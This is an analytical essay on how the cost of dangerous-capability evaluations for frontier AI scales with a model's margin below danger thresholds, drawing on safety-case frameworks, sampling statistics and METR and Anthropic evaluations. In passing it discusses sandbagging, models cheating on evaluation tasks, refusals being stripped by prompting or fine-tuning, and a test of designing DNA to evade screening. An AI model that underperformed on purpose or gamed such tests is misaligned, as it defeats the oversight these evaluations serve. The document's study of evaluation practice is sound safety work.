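# Does the cost of evaluating an AI model depend on its distance from danger thresholds or on its capability?

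## What the claim says and what an evaluation costs

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could contribute to mass harm. These abilities typically include helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, and conducting AI research on their own. Developers call these tests capability evaluations and compare the results with danger thresholds. A danger threshold is a level of ability, set in a developer's or a government's policy, above which a model needs stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such policies. Under each policy, reaching a threshold triggers tighter security and stricter conditions on release.

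Biological weapons are the clearest example. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives as a typical threshold the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy such a weapon. A company can't test directly whether a new model crosses that threshold, because doing so would mean making the weapon. Instead, it asks the model safer questions, for example about virology, or watches beginners attempt harmless laboratory work with the model's help. If the model does badly, the company makes an inability argument, which is that release is safe because the model could not help with a weapon even if someone tried to make it do so.

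One view is that evaluating a model costs little when the model is far below the danger threshold and becomes expensive close to it, so a very capable model could still cost little to clear if the threshold were further away. The rival view is that more capable models cost more to test wherever the threshold is.

### What an inability argument has to show

The argument is a kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain introduced the format for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the format to AI and sorted the arguments a developer can make into four types, which they illustrated with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability),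 if he is in jail (control), if he does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service credibly vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). Filters, access limits and monitoring are forms of control. A case that rests on them is called a safeguards argument, and a developer who makes one concedes that the model could do harm. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability first and to move along the list as models grew more powerful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses a close variant of this list, with alignment in place of trustworthiness and without deference.

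Inability is a strict standard because it has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and users have removed every restriction. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen but refuses to does not meet it. The term is sometimes used more loosely. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, offers refusal training as support for the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it. That seems like weak support, because refusals are among the easier things to remove. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers keep low-refusal versions of their models for testing, since even people with few resources can get past refusals with clever prompts or a little more training.

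Clymer and colleagues say a developer has to establish several things. First, a red team (people who play the attacker) must have listed the ways to cause the harm, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot for detailed instructions. The red team must also have designed proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the harmful task, chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real thing either. The paper's example is scoring above 50 per cent on questions about bioweapon development. The developer must then show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after being trained on human demonstrations of how to do them, and that this training brings out whatever ability the model has. Finally, the developer must show that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers would be.

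Most of the expense arises because it is harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. A developer can show that the ability exists by getting the model to use it, but showing that it is absent requires ruling out that a better prompt, a better tool or more training would have brought it out. The work of getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it has no natural end point.

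### The template of 2024

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest worked version of the argument. It was produced by the UK government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper applies the argument to cyberattacks and notes that developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out. The institute expects the approach to carry over to other kinds of risk, so the biological example can be used alongside the cyberattack one.

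1. The developer picks risk models. Each joins a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target: say, a technical non-expert who finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Only the easiest ones need testing, on the reasoning that a model too weak for these is too weak for harder ones. A biological counterpart would be a beginner who tries to produce a known pathogen.
2. The developer turns each risk model into proxy tasks. For cyberattacks these are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Each set of puzzles gets a pass mark, ideally from experiments that show how people at different levels of skill perform unaided. For biology the tasks might be virology troubleshooting questions with professional scores as the yardstick.
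3. The developer runs the evaluation. It can automate the whole thing, automate it with a person overseeing, or hold an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with the model's help and without it. Goemans and colleagues call uplift trials expensive and methodologically difficult.
4. The results support a claim, for example that the model cannot lift a non-expert to the standard of a cybersecurity apprentice. This claim supports the one above it, and so on up to the statement that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

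Each link in the argument needs its own supporting claim: that the puzzles resemble real attacks, that the pass mark is in the right place, and that elicitation was thorough enough. How much elicitation is enough depends on which attackers the developer is considering. A limited effort may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, but the template's highest standard applies if the attacker is a hostile state. That standard requires the developer to give the model tools, build specialised software around it and train it further, in repeated rounds until the gains become small.

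Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways the chain can break. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model happens to be bad at. Outsiders may know elicitation tricks that they keep to themselves. A state may hold better training data than the evaluators do. For the last two, they propose setting the threshold low enough that some hidden ability would not matter. Distance from danger then makes up for knowledge the evaluators lack, but only while the model still scores below that lower threshold.

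### Distance from the threshold

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, its plain-language account of the template, calls the inability argument a good one for systems "with low enough capabilities" but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the thresholds. It gives three reasons for doubt: the tests may not capture the abilities that matter, the thresholds may be in the wrong place, and the model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). More capable systems will then need more complex arguments, with safeguards among the premises.

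That passage conflates two ideas. Doubt about where the pass mark belongs matters mainly when a model is close to it, since a misplaced mark does little damage when the model is far away. Sandbagging requires a model sophisticated enough to underperform deliberately, and such a model could do so far below a threshold as well as just beneath it.

Clymer and colleagues call a model's distance from the dangerous ability its "margin of safety". They recommend measuring it on a continuous scale, using easier versions of the dangerous task. If the hardest version a model can manage is still far simpler than an unaided cyberattack, the gap in difficulty is the margin. They consider GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they still find it hard to rule out that later improvements in the software around the model would make it dangerous. They conclude that a developer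 must show a *large* margin before the argument counts as conservative.

They rate inability arguments highly for practicality and maximum strength, but "weak" for scalability. The low rating means that the argument will not work for systems able to automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies, because such systems would probably already have some of the dangerous abilities. The argument fails there because the model has passed a danger threshold. This leaves open whether a very capable model that was still safely below a threshold would be hard to test.

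The size of the margin a model needs depends partly on what might happen after release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case with two buffers. One covers a year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software, and the other covers further training with more than a tenth of the computing used in the original training run. Once progress has used up the buffers, the developer has to write a new case. The numbers are illustrative, but under this design a model can fail even if it is below the threshold on the day of the test.

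The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to stating the cost claim as industry practice. Where a new model improves on older ones, it writes, the need for further assessment depends mainly on how close the model might be to a threshold and on how far automated test scores can predict real-world ability. Far from the threshold, even a large measurement error would not suggest danger. Its report describes three kinds of assessment:

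| Kind of assessment | What the developer does | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compares scores with those of a model already assessed | Days |
| Bottleneck | Tests for a skill that experts think attackers lack | A few days to a couple of weeks near a threshold, longer if findings call for it |
| Threat simulation | Has people or the model act out a large part of an attack with safe substitutes | "Extremely resource intensive"; may not be feasible for every model |

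The first of these supports a comparative argument, that a model is acceptable because it is no more capable than one already assessed. Developers move down the table when the cheaper assessment no longer settles whether the model is acceptable, though the Forum notes that they may run several kinds in parallel. According to its report, many developers may also set in advance a jump in performance or a length of time that triggers a fuller assessment regardless of how far away the threshold seems, which a strict version of the claim would have to explain.

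### Capability and proximity

Call the threshold T and the model's capability C, both on whatever scale the test uses. The margin is T minus C. A finding, with stated confidence, that the margin is above zero is a rule-out. The claim is then that the cost of a rule-out rises as the margin shrinks, and that someone who knows the margin learns nothing more about the cost from knowing C. The rival view is that cost rises with C even when the margin stays the same. Both could be partly right, in which case

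cost = f(T − C) + g(C)

where f grows as the margin shrinks and g grows with capability. The dispute is over how much of the bill each part accounts for.

When the threshold is fixed, cost records cannot show whether cost depends on distance from the threshold or on capability. If T is 100 and a company releases three models with capabilities of 50, 70 and 90, the margin shrinks from 50 to 30 to 10 as capability rises by the same steps. If each model is more expensive to test than the last, the costs fit either view, as well as any mixture of f and g. Some of the link between cost and proximity is also a matter of policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, records that developers commit to checking whether models are *approaching* thresholds. A company that follows such a policy may spend more near the threshold because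 its rules require it, regardless of how hard the measurement is.

The two explanations predict different costs only where something other than C changes the margin. For example, thresholds may differ between fields, so that one model is close to the threshold for biology and far from the one for autonomous AI research. If cost depends on proximity, the company should spend heavily on the biology tests and lightly on the others. If it depends on capability, spending on both should grow. The comparison is imperfect because a model's ability differs between fields, and laboratory work costs more than software tests in any case.

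A company may also move a threshold. The model is the same the day after, the margin is not, and a change in testing effort would then be good evidence for proximity, unless the company moved the line *because* testing against the old one had become too burdensome. And a model may pass a threshold. Nobody then has to rule anything out, so the cost that comes from proximity should fall away, while any cost that comes from capability should stay. (The company takes on the cost of a safeguards argument instead.)

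T minus C suggests more precision than anyone has. Policies mostly state thresholds in words, and Goemans and colleagues deliberately chose a qualitative one, arguing that nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds reliably. In practice, a developer observes the distance between a test score and a pass mark that experts have judged reasonable.

### What goes into the bill

The most obvious cost is the time staff spend thinking through the threats, writing the tests, working on elicitation, reading the transcripts and setting out the argument. Buhl and colleagues count the documentation as a separate cost. Developers also use outside experts, such as virologists who supply questions and baselines, or organisations like SecureBio, which has assessed the biological risks of OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Uplift trials need human participants, whom the developer has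 to recruit, supervise and usually pay. Computing has become a serious cost for tests in which the model works through long tasks as an agent. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports about $40,000 for 21,730 such runs, covering nine models on nine general-purpose tests, and estimates that repeating each run eight times for reliability would raise the total to about $320,000. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, puts the cost of a whole programme of thorough testing at millions a year.

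Calendar time is also a cost, because a company forgoes revenue and may lose ground to a competitor if testing delays a release. For a large developer, a few weeks of delay could easily outweigh every other cost on the list.

A developer pays to build a test once and to run it on each model. It can spread the building cost over every model it tests until saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test no longer shows how able they are. Building can cost more than running. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. The new version would need serious, unpublished software flaws, and a single one sells for $50,000 to $100,000. How the developer accounts for such a purchase affects whether cost appears to depend on distance from the threshold.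 If it charges the full amount to the first model that needs the test, cost seems to jump as that model nears the threshold, but most of the jump disappears if it spreads the amount over the next five models.

Developers seldom publish any of these sums, and they disclose little even about their methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. It found that all three gave too little detail on examples of test material and the conditions of elicitation. Meta disclosed neither the method nor the scope of its weapons-related tests of Llama 4, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Some of this reticence is for safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary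 Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reserves in-depth methods for trusted networks because a full account of a biological test could itself be hazardous.

Evidence about cost therefore has to come from rough proxies: which kinds of test a developer ran, how many experts it brought in, and how long the work took. The number of experts doesn't show how many hours they worked. Duration is the most misleading proxy, because a short test may have been cheap or just rushed, and some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

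## How a smaller margin demands more precise measurement

Part of the argument that cost depends on the margin is statistical. A test score estimates how often a model would succeed over very many attempts, and the number of attempts needed to be confident that this rate is below a threshold rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

### Trials and the margin

Suppose a developer has a model attempt a proxy task N times, and each attempt independently succeeds with the same probability p. The share of successes will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p) ÷ N), the standard error. To show that p is below a threshold, the developer has to get the standard error down to a small fraction of the margin between p and the threshold. If the margin halves, the standard error has to halve too, which takes four times as many attempts because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of N. The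 number of attempts needed therefore grows roughly as one over the margin squared.

N also depends on how often the developer is prepared to be wrong. It could clear a model that is really at the line, or fail to clear one that is really below it. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of trials. With a 5 per cent chance of each mistake, it becomes

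N = [1.645 × (√(L(1 − L)) + √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (L − p)]²

where L is the line. The 1.645 comes from the normal curve: a result strays further than 1.645 standard errors in a given direction only 5 per cent of the time. The table applies the formula to a line at 50 per cent success. Its last column prices each attempt at $1.84, the average for the 21,730 agent runs in Hugging Face's tally.

| True success rate | Margin | Attempts needed | Computing cost |
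|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 points | 11 | $20 |
| 30% | 20 points | 63 | $116 |
| 45% | 5 points | 1,077 | about $2,000 |
| 48% | 2 points | about 6,760 | about $12,400 |

The figure of 11 is a little low because the normal curve fits badly with so few attempts. NIST recommends adding 1 divided by the margin, which raises the figure to 14. An exact calculation gives 13.

The position of the threshold also matters. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the chance of passing is 50 per cent, so a five-point margin requires 1,077 attempts below a 50 per cent threshold but only about 290 below a 10 per cent threshold. That difference is a factor of nearly four, whereas narrowing the margin from 20 points to two multiplies the number of attempts by more than a hundred.

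### Stopping early

The table assumes that the developer knows the margin beforehand, but finding the margin is the purpose of the test. A developer that wants to be able to clear a model at 45 per cent would have to plan 1,077 attempts for every model, including those whose results would be clear after far fewer. Sequential testing avoids this by letting the developer check the results as they come in and stop once they are conclusive.

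The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic method in 1945. In a test built to tell a success rate of 45 per cent from one of 50, the developer keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results so far at 45 per cent to their probability at 50. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 1.1 (0.55 ÷ 0.50) and each success by 0.9 (0.45 ÷ 0.50). If the ratio reaches 19, the developer clears the model, and if it falls to one-nineteenth, the developer does not clear it. Those limits keep both error rates at about 5 per cent.

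By Wald's approximation, a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would pass after about 40 attempts on average, one at 30 per cent after about 84, and one at 45 per cent after about 530. The test runs longest, at about 860 attempts, for a model halfway between the two rates. Above that point it gets shorter again, and a model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time would fail after about 65 attempts. Showing that a model is well above a line takes roughly as few attempts as showing that it is well below, so this part of the cost peaks around the line and then declines, even as models keep improving.

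A developer can't apply the ordinary 5 per cent rule after every batch, because each extra check raises the chance of a false result. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, a technique borrowed from clinical trials. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a range of plausible scores that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it.

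On ordinary benchmarks, larger margins allow more savings. Arviv and colleagues simulated early stopping on records from 206 models that handle both images and text. They used 30 per cent of the full sample when they dropped models once they were confidently below 60 points and measured the rest to within two points, compared with 50 per cent when they measured every model to within two points. Separately, when they compared pairs of models, a gap of more than two points usually saved at least 60 per cent of the work, while a gap under 1.2 points typically required the whole benchmark.

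*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a similar contrast for 395 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Identifying the top three models took 6.2 per cent of the full evaluation across all 395, because most were far from the boundary, but 31 per cent among the twenty highest scorers alone. These leaderboards have thousands of ready-made questions, which tests for dangerous abilities seldom have.

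Some of the savings do not depend on a danger threshold. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested a rule that stops once a score is precise enough, which saved an average of 73 per cent of trials with pass-or-fail results and 95 per cent with continuous scores. A continuous score gives more information per trial, so a developer that can award partial credit needs fewer trials at any given margin.

### Several abilities at once

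A danger threshold usually concerns more than one ability. To argue that a model can't help with a biological weapon, a developer might test its knowledge of how to obtain materials, its laboratory troubleshooting and its planning, each against its own pass mark. Statisticians study this as the thresholding bandit problem, in which the task is to find which of several unknown averages lie above a threshold, using as few samples as possible.

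Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, worked out how hard this is. They measure difficulty by

H = Σ 1 ÷ (|μᵢ − τ| + ε)²

where μᵢ is the average of option i, τ is the threshold and ε is a tolerance: mistakes about options within ε of the threshold do not count. With T samples in total, the chance of any mistake falls roughly as e^(−T/H), apart from constants and smaller terms, and they proved that no method can do better than this order. The number of samples needed is therefore proportional to H. The formula uses the absolute distance, so an option above the threshold counts the same as one equally far below it.

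If five abilities have margins of 40, 40, 30, 20 and 5 points and the tolerance is zero, their contributions to H are 6.25, 6.25, 11.1, 25 and 400. The ability nearest its threshold accounts for 89 per cent of the total, so evaluation can be costly even when the other four abilities are far from their thresholds.

The algorithm of Locatelli and colleagues reduces the total number of samples by taking most of them from options near the threshold. At each step, it estimates every option's distance from the threshold, multiplies that distance by the square root of the number of samples already taken from that option, and samples next where the product is smallest. *Thresholding Graph Bandits with GrAPL* (LeJeune, Dasarathy and Baraniuk, 2020) compares this with a plan that samples every option equally. The equal plan must give every option as many samples as the hardest one needs, so in the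 example its difficulty would be 5 × 400 = 2,000 instead of about 449. The paper also shows that results for one option can inform estimates for similar ones, which would help if skill at one kind of laboratory problem predicts skill at another.

Knowing the order of the options helps too. *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* (Garivier, Ménard and Rossi, 2017) studies early drug trials, where doctors look for the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target and know that toxicity rises with the dose. To reach a very low risk of error, a trial needs to concentrate only on the best dose and its two neighbours. The required number of patients still grows without limit as the target approaches the midpoint between the toxicities of two doses, where neither dose is clearly closer. An evaluator with tasks ordered by difficulty is in a similar position, because a model that fails the easier tasks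 will probably fail the harder ones.

The tolerance is the part of this theory that developers can use most directly. Without it, H becomes infinite when an option sits exactly on the threshold. A developer can limit the amount of measurement needed by choosing a range around the threshold in which it accepts wrong answers. With a danger threshold, it can accept errors only on the cautious side, which is another reason to set the pass mark below the level it considers dangerous.

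### Where more trials stop helping

On the table's figures, sampling error alone could not make an automated test expensive. Even with a two-point margin, the computing costs about $12,400, which is very little for a company that trains leading models. Long agent tasks cost more per attempt, but the larger problem is that the formula treats every attempt as an independent draw, while real tests repeat a limited set of tasks that differ from one another.

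With m tasks and r runs of each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is roughly

B ÷ m + W ÷ (m × r)

where B measures how much the model's true success rate varies between tasks, and W how much luck varies between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a developer has 50 tasks, and the model's success rates on them have a standard deviation of 30 points. At the error rates used above, no number of repeats could then place a model below a line less than about 14 points away. A five-point margin would take about 390 tasks, even with unlimited runs of each. (If the developer defines the line as a score on those exact 50 tasks, this error disappears. It then has to show that the 50 tasks represent the danger, which is the same problem in another place.)

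METR's measurements of autonomous ability run into this limit. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. It still reports wide intervals, and says that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The revised suite in METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Extra runs require computing, but to add a long task, someone has to design it and skilled people have to spend a day or more completing it for comparison.

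More trials do not reduce uncertainty about where the threshold lies, either. Suppose experts estimate the threshold at 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Even if a developer knew that its model's true rate was exactly 45 per cent, it could be only 84 per cent confident that the rate was below the threshold. To be 95 per cent confident, it would need a margin of at least eight points. A model at 30 per cent would be below any plausible threshold, so the developer could ignore this uncertainty.

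Reducing that doubt takes expert work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a threshold where a model can help an amateur build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases the ability to cause severe harm. The paper says that deciding what counts as meaningful and which weapons are in scope takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. Cybersecurity thresholds may be more concrete. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) suggests testing whether the model's attacks get past specific security products that meet the standard for critical infrastructure. It also recommends testing both at the critical level and within a certain margin of it, so a developer needs tasks of several difficulties even when only one threshold matters.

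This supports the view that evaluation costs more when the margin is smaller, though more of the money goes to experts and new tasks than to repeated runs. The cost is also uneven from one model to the next, because the developer can reuse that work for later models.

The squared margin matters a great deal when each trial is a person. In an uplift trial, a developer may want to show that the model raises people's success rate by less than some limit. If about half the participants succeed with or without the model, and the true uplift is 20 percentage points below the limit, the trial needs about 270 participants in all, by the formula's logic. If the true uplift is five points below the limit, it needs about 4,300. Recruiting 4,300 beginners for weeks of laboratory work is hardly realistic, so the developer will probably have to settle for a weaker conclusion.

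### The margin as a budget

So far the only uncertainty has been over how able the model was on the day, in the form in which the developer tested it. A rule-out has to hold for longer and against more inventive people. It is useful to think of the margin as a budget that covers several allowances:

measured score + measurement error + missed elicitation + later improvement by users + progress before the next test < threshold

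When the margin is wide, the developer can use a generous guess for each allowance and still stay below the threshold. As the margin shrinks, those guesses eventually push the estimate over the threshold, and the developer has to replace them with measurements.

Elicitation is the hardest to quantify. In its 2024 guidelines, an early attempt to make it manageable, METR proposed that evaluators do some basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, don't reflect the model's ability, so the evaluator fixes them or counts the run as a success. Real failures, such as muddled reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious remedy. The evaluator tries to fix them on practice tasks but leaves any that appear in the final test. Some failures have a fix that would cause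 trouble elsewhere, as when a model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of budget. The evaluator can patch these in the final test or try to train them away beforehand.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that their safety margin covers what more elicitation, scale and time would add. METR suggested checking such declarations later by having another team try to beat the score. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with this method. The procedure helps by limiting the allowance to failures that are hard to fix, but it doesn't establish how many points a developer should set aside for them.

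In a 2025 paper, Google DeepMind also left open how much effort to put into elicitation, since it has no clear stopping point. It considered putting in more effort than any attacker would to be probably too conservative. The paper cites work from 2024 that raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Gains that large would exceed most margins, so a developer whose model is close to a threshold practically has to try such improvements itself.

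Practice seems to have lagged behind the advice. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, and found limited evidence that it was doing so. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound on ability and leaving a conservative safety margin above it. This is easy to do when a model is far below the danger threshold. Close to the threshold, a developer that did this would have to stop arguing that its models lack the dangerous ability, even for models that are in fact below the threshold.

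The allowance for progress depends on how often the developer tests. Google DeepMind describes developers setting safety buffers either in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training scale. The developer then picks a test result that indicates the model is one buffer away from the threshold, which leaves time to prepare safeguards. A buffer set in months has to cover a larger capability increase when progress is faster. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a six-month buffer has to cover a 1.8-fold increase, and if it doubles every four months, a 2.8-fold increase. A developer's margin can therefore become too small even if its latest model hasn't changed, because the developer expects the next one sooner.

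A developer can respond to a smaller margin by testing more often. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model might reach a danger threshold before the next assessment. The company says it may test more frequently or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate. The reviewers complain that the company doesn't say what the buffer is, which makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the buffer has run out. Outside testers may be unable to keep to a shorter schedule. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its measurements or lead it to skip some models.

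According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for developers to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps and limitations in their evaluations. A model policy from METR (2025), partly derived from the code, also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

### One model, two thresholds

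METR's late 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is an example of a wide margin. METR wanted to know whether that model, or one developed over the following six months, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or sustain itself outside human control. It estimated a 50 per cent time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then checked how much various errors could change that estimate.

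| Assumption | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven flawed tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes | 3 h 50 min |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 5 h 50 min |
| Worst case for OpenAI's models by April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |

METR set no exact danger threshold. It judged that most reasonable projections for the six months stayed under 20 hours and that even 20 hours would fall short of what either danger required. With that margin, METR could leave some uncertainties unresolved because none seemed large enough to change its conclusion. It tested the model with two other sets of supporting software, and both seemed to do worse, though it could not run them on exactly the same tasks. It also relied, without independent verification, on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had suppressed the relevant abilities and that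 the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

However, the margin was smaller than it looks. If the corrections for cheating and flawed tasks multiply, and both apply to the worst case, that case rises from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 24.5 hours. METR did not make that calculation, and the errors are unlikely to all run in the same direction. But that figure would put the model past the 20 hours for which METR argued, in a range where METR offered no judgement. The evaluation also took a fair amount of computing and labour. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, and read through many failed runs by hand.

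Now suppose the danger threshold had been six hours. The model and its scores are the same, so any extra work comes only from the smaller margin. The main estimate is still less than half the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is only ten minutes below it. If the horizon doubled every four to seven months, the range METR considered, the upper end would reach the threshold in five to nine days. The corrections for cheating and flawed tasks would together raise the main estimate to about 4 hours 55 minutes, before any allowance for better elicitation.

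To keep an inability argument, METR would have to address each item. If the uncertainty comes mostly from the choice of tasks, halving the interval would take about four times as many tasks, roughly 680 instead of 170, and the long ones would need human completion times. METR would have to check successful runs for flaws as carefully as failed ones, since it notes that removing flaws only from failures biases the result upwards. It would also need a proper comparison of the software around the model, further training of the model on the dangerous tasks, and probably a second team to try to beat the result. Checking OpenAI's assurances would require access that the company may not want to give. With only days of progress covered, METR would have to repeat the work almost as soon as it finished.

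This same model had different margins in different fields. OpenAI reported in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that it did not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In biology, OpenAI treated the model as High and applied the corresponding safeguards, so it did not need to rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

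## Why the cheap tests give out first

The sample-size calculations assume that a developer keeps using the same test as the margin shrinks, but with biological weapons it usually can't. Once a model passes a test, repeating it adds nothing to an inability argument, so the developer has to use a harder test, which is slower and needs more people.

### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

Making a biological weapon takes many skills, such as finding a method, adapting it to the laboratory at hand and working out why it fails. A model that can't answer questions a working virologist finds routine is unlikely to guide a beginner through the whole process. Failing an easy proxy task is therefore good evidence that a model can't provide this help, but passing shows only that it has one of the necessary skills. The model may still be of little use to someone who has no laboratory experience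 and doesn't know what to ask.

A made-up example shows how a failed test can be more informative than a passed one. A developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model could help a beginner make a weapon. It has a quiz that a model with this ability would pass 95 per cent of the time, and a model without it 60 per cent of the time. If the model fails, the developer's estimate drops from 20 per cent to 3. If it passes, the estimate rises only to 28 per cent. If the quiz is so easy that every leading model passes, with or without the ability, a pass leaves the estimate at 20 per cent.

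Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, dispute that failing a test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability. They argue that evaluations establish only a lower bound on a model's ability, because nobody can tell when elicitation is complete. They allow that, for misuse by people, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers would. A narrow failure on a hard test is also weaker evidence of safety than a failure on an easy one, because the model would need only a little hidden ability to be dangerous, rather than a great deal. So as developers move to harder tests, they see fewer failures, and each failure reassures them less.

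### From quizzes to the laboratory

Developers have roughly five kinds of biology test, each closer than the last to what an attacker would have to do. The costs in the table come from METR (2026), a post on the lessons of a large laboratory trial.

| Kind of test | What a poor result can rule out | Who takes part | Time | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Enough knowledge to troubleshoot laboratory work | Experts, to write questions and set a human score | Days at most for each new model | About $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build two leading tests |
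| Automated multi-step tasks | The ability to design a whole stage of the work unaided | Experts, to design the tasks and the scoring | Hours to days for each new model | None |
| Expert red-teaming | Guidance as good as a leading specialist's | From a few specialists to more than a dozen | Hours to days of each expert's time | None |
| Written uplift trial | Enough help for people to write a workable plan | Usually 10 to 60 people, plus graders | Up to 16 hours per person | None |
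| Laboratory trial | A large improvement in beginners' practical work | 153 beginners in the largest trial, plus staff and assessors | Eight weeks of sessions, and more than a year of work in all | $1.9 million |

The knowledge questions were the first to stop being useful. The cheaper of the two tests in the table is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology, often with images. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 58 per cent on a version where the experts averaged 22, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The other test, LAB-Bench, came out in July 2024. By that September, an OpenAI model scored 75 per cent on its questions about fixing faulty laboratory instructions, where experts with internet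 access scored about 79, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

Automated multi-step tasks remained useful a little longer. In two of Anthropic's tasks, the model has to plan how to acquire a pathogen, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Another task tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. That result would normally support an inability argument, but Anthropic intends to retire the test because it doubts the scoring, which may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not.

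Red-teaming relies on expert judgment instead of an answer key. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and rate how much it added, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). The median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. A panel like this can keep producing useful ratings long after models have mastered a fixed quiz, because experts can always ask new questions. However, the ratings are opinions, and each new model needs a new panel.

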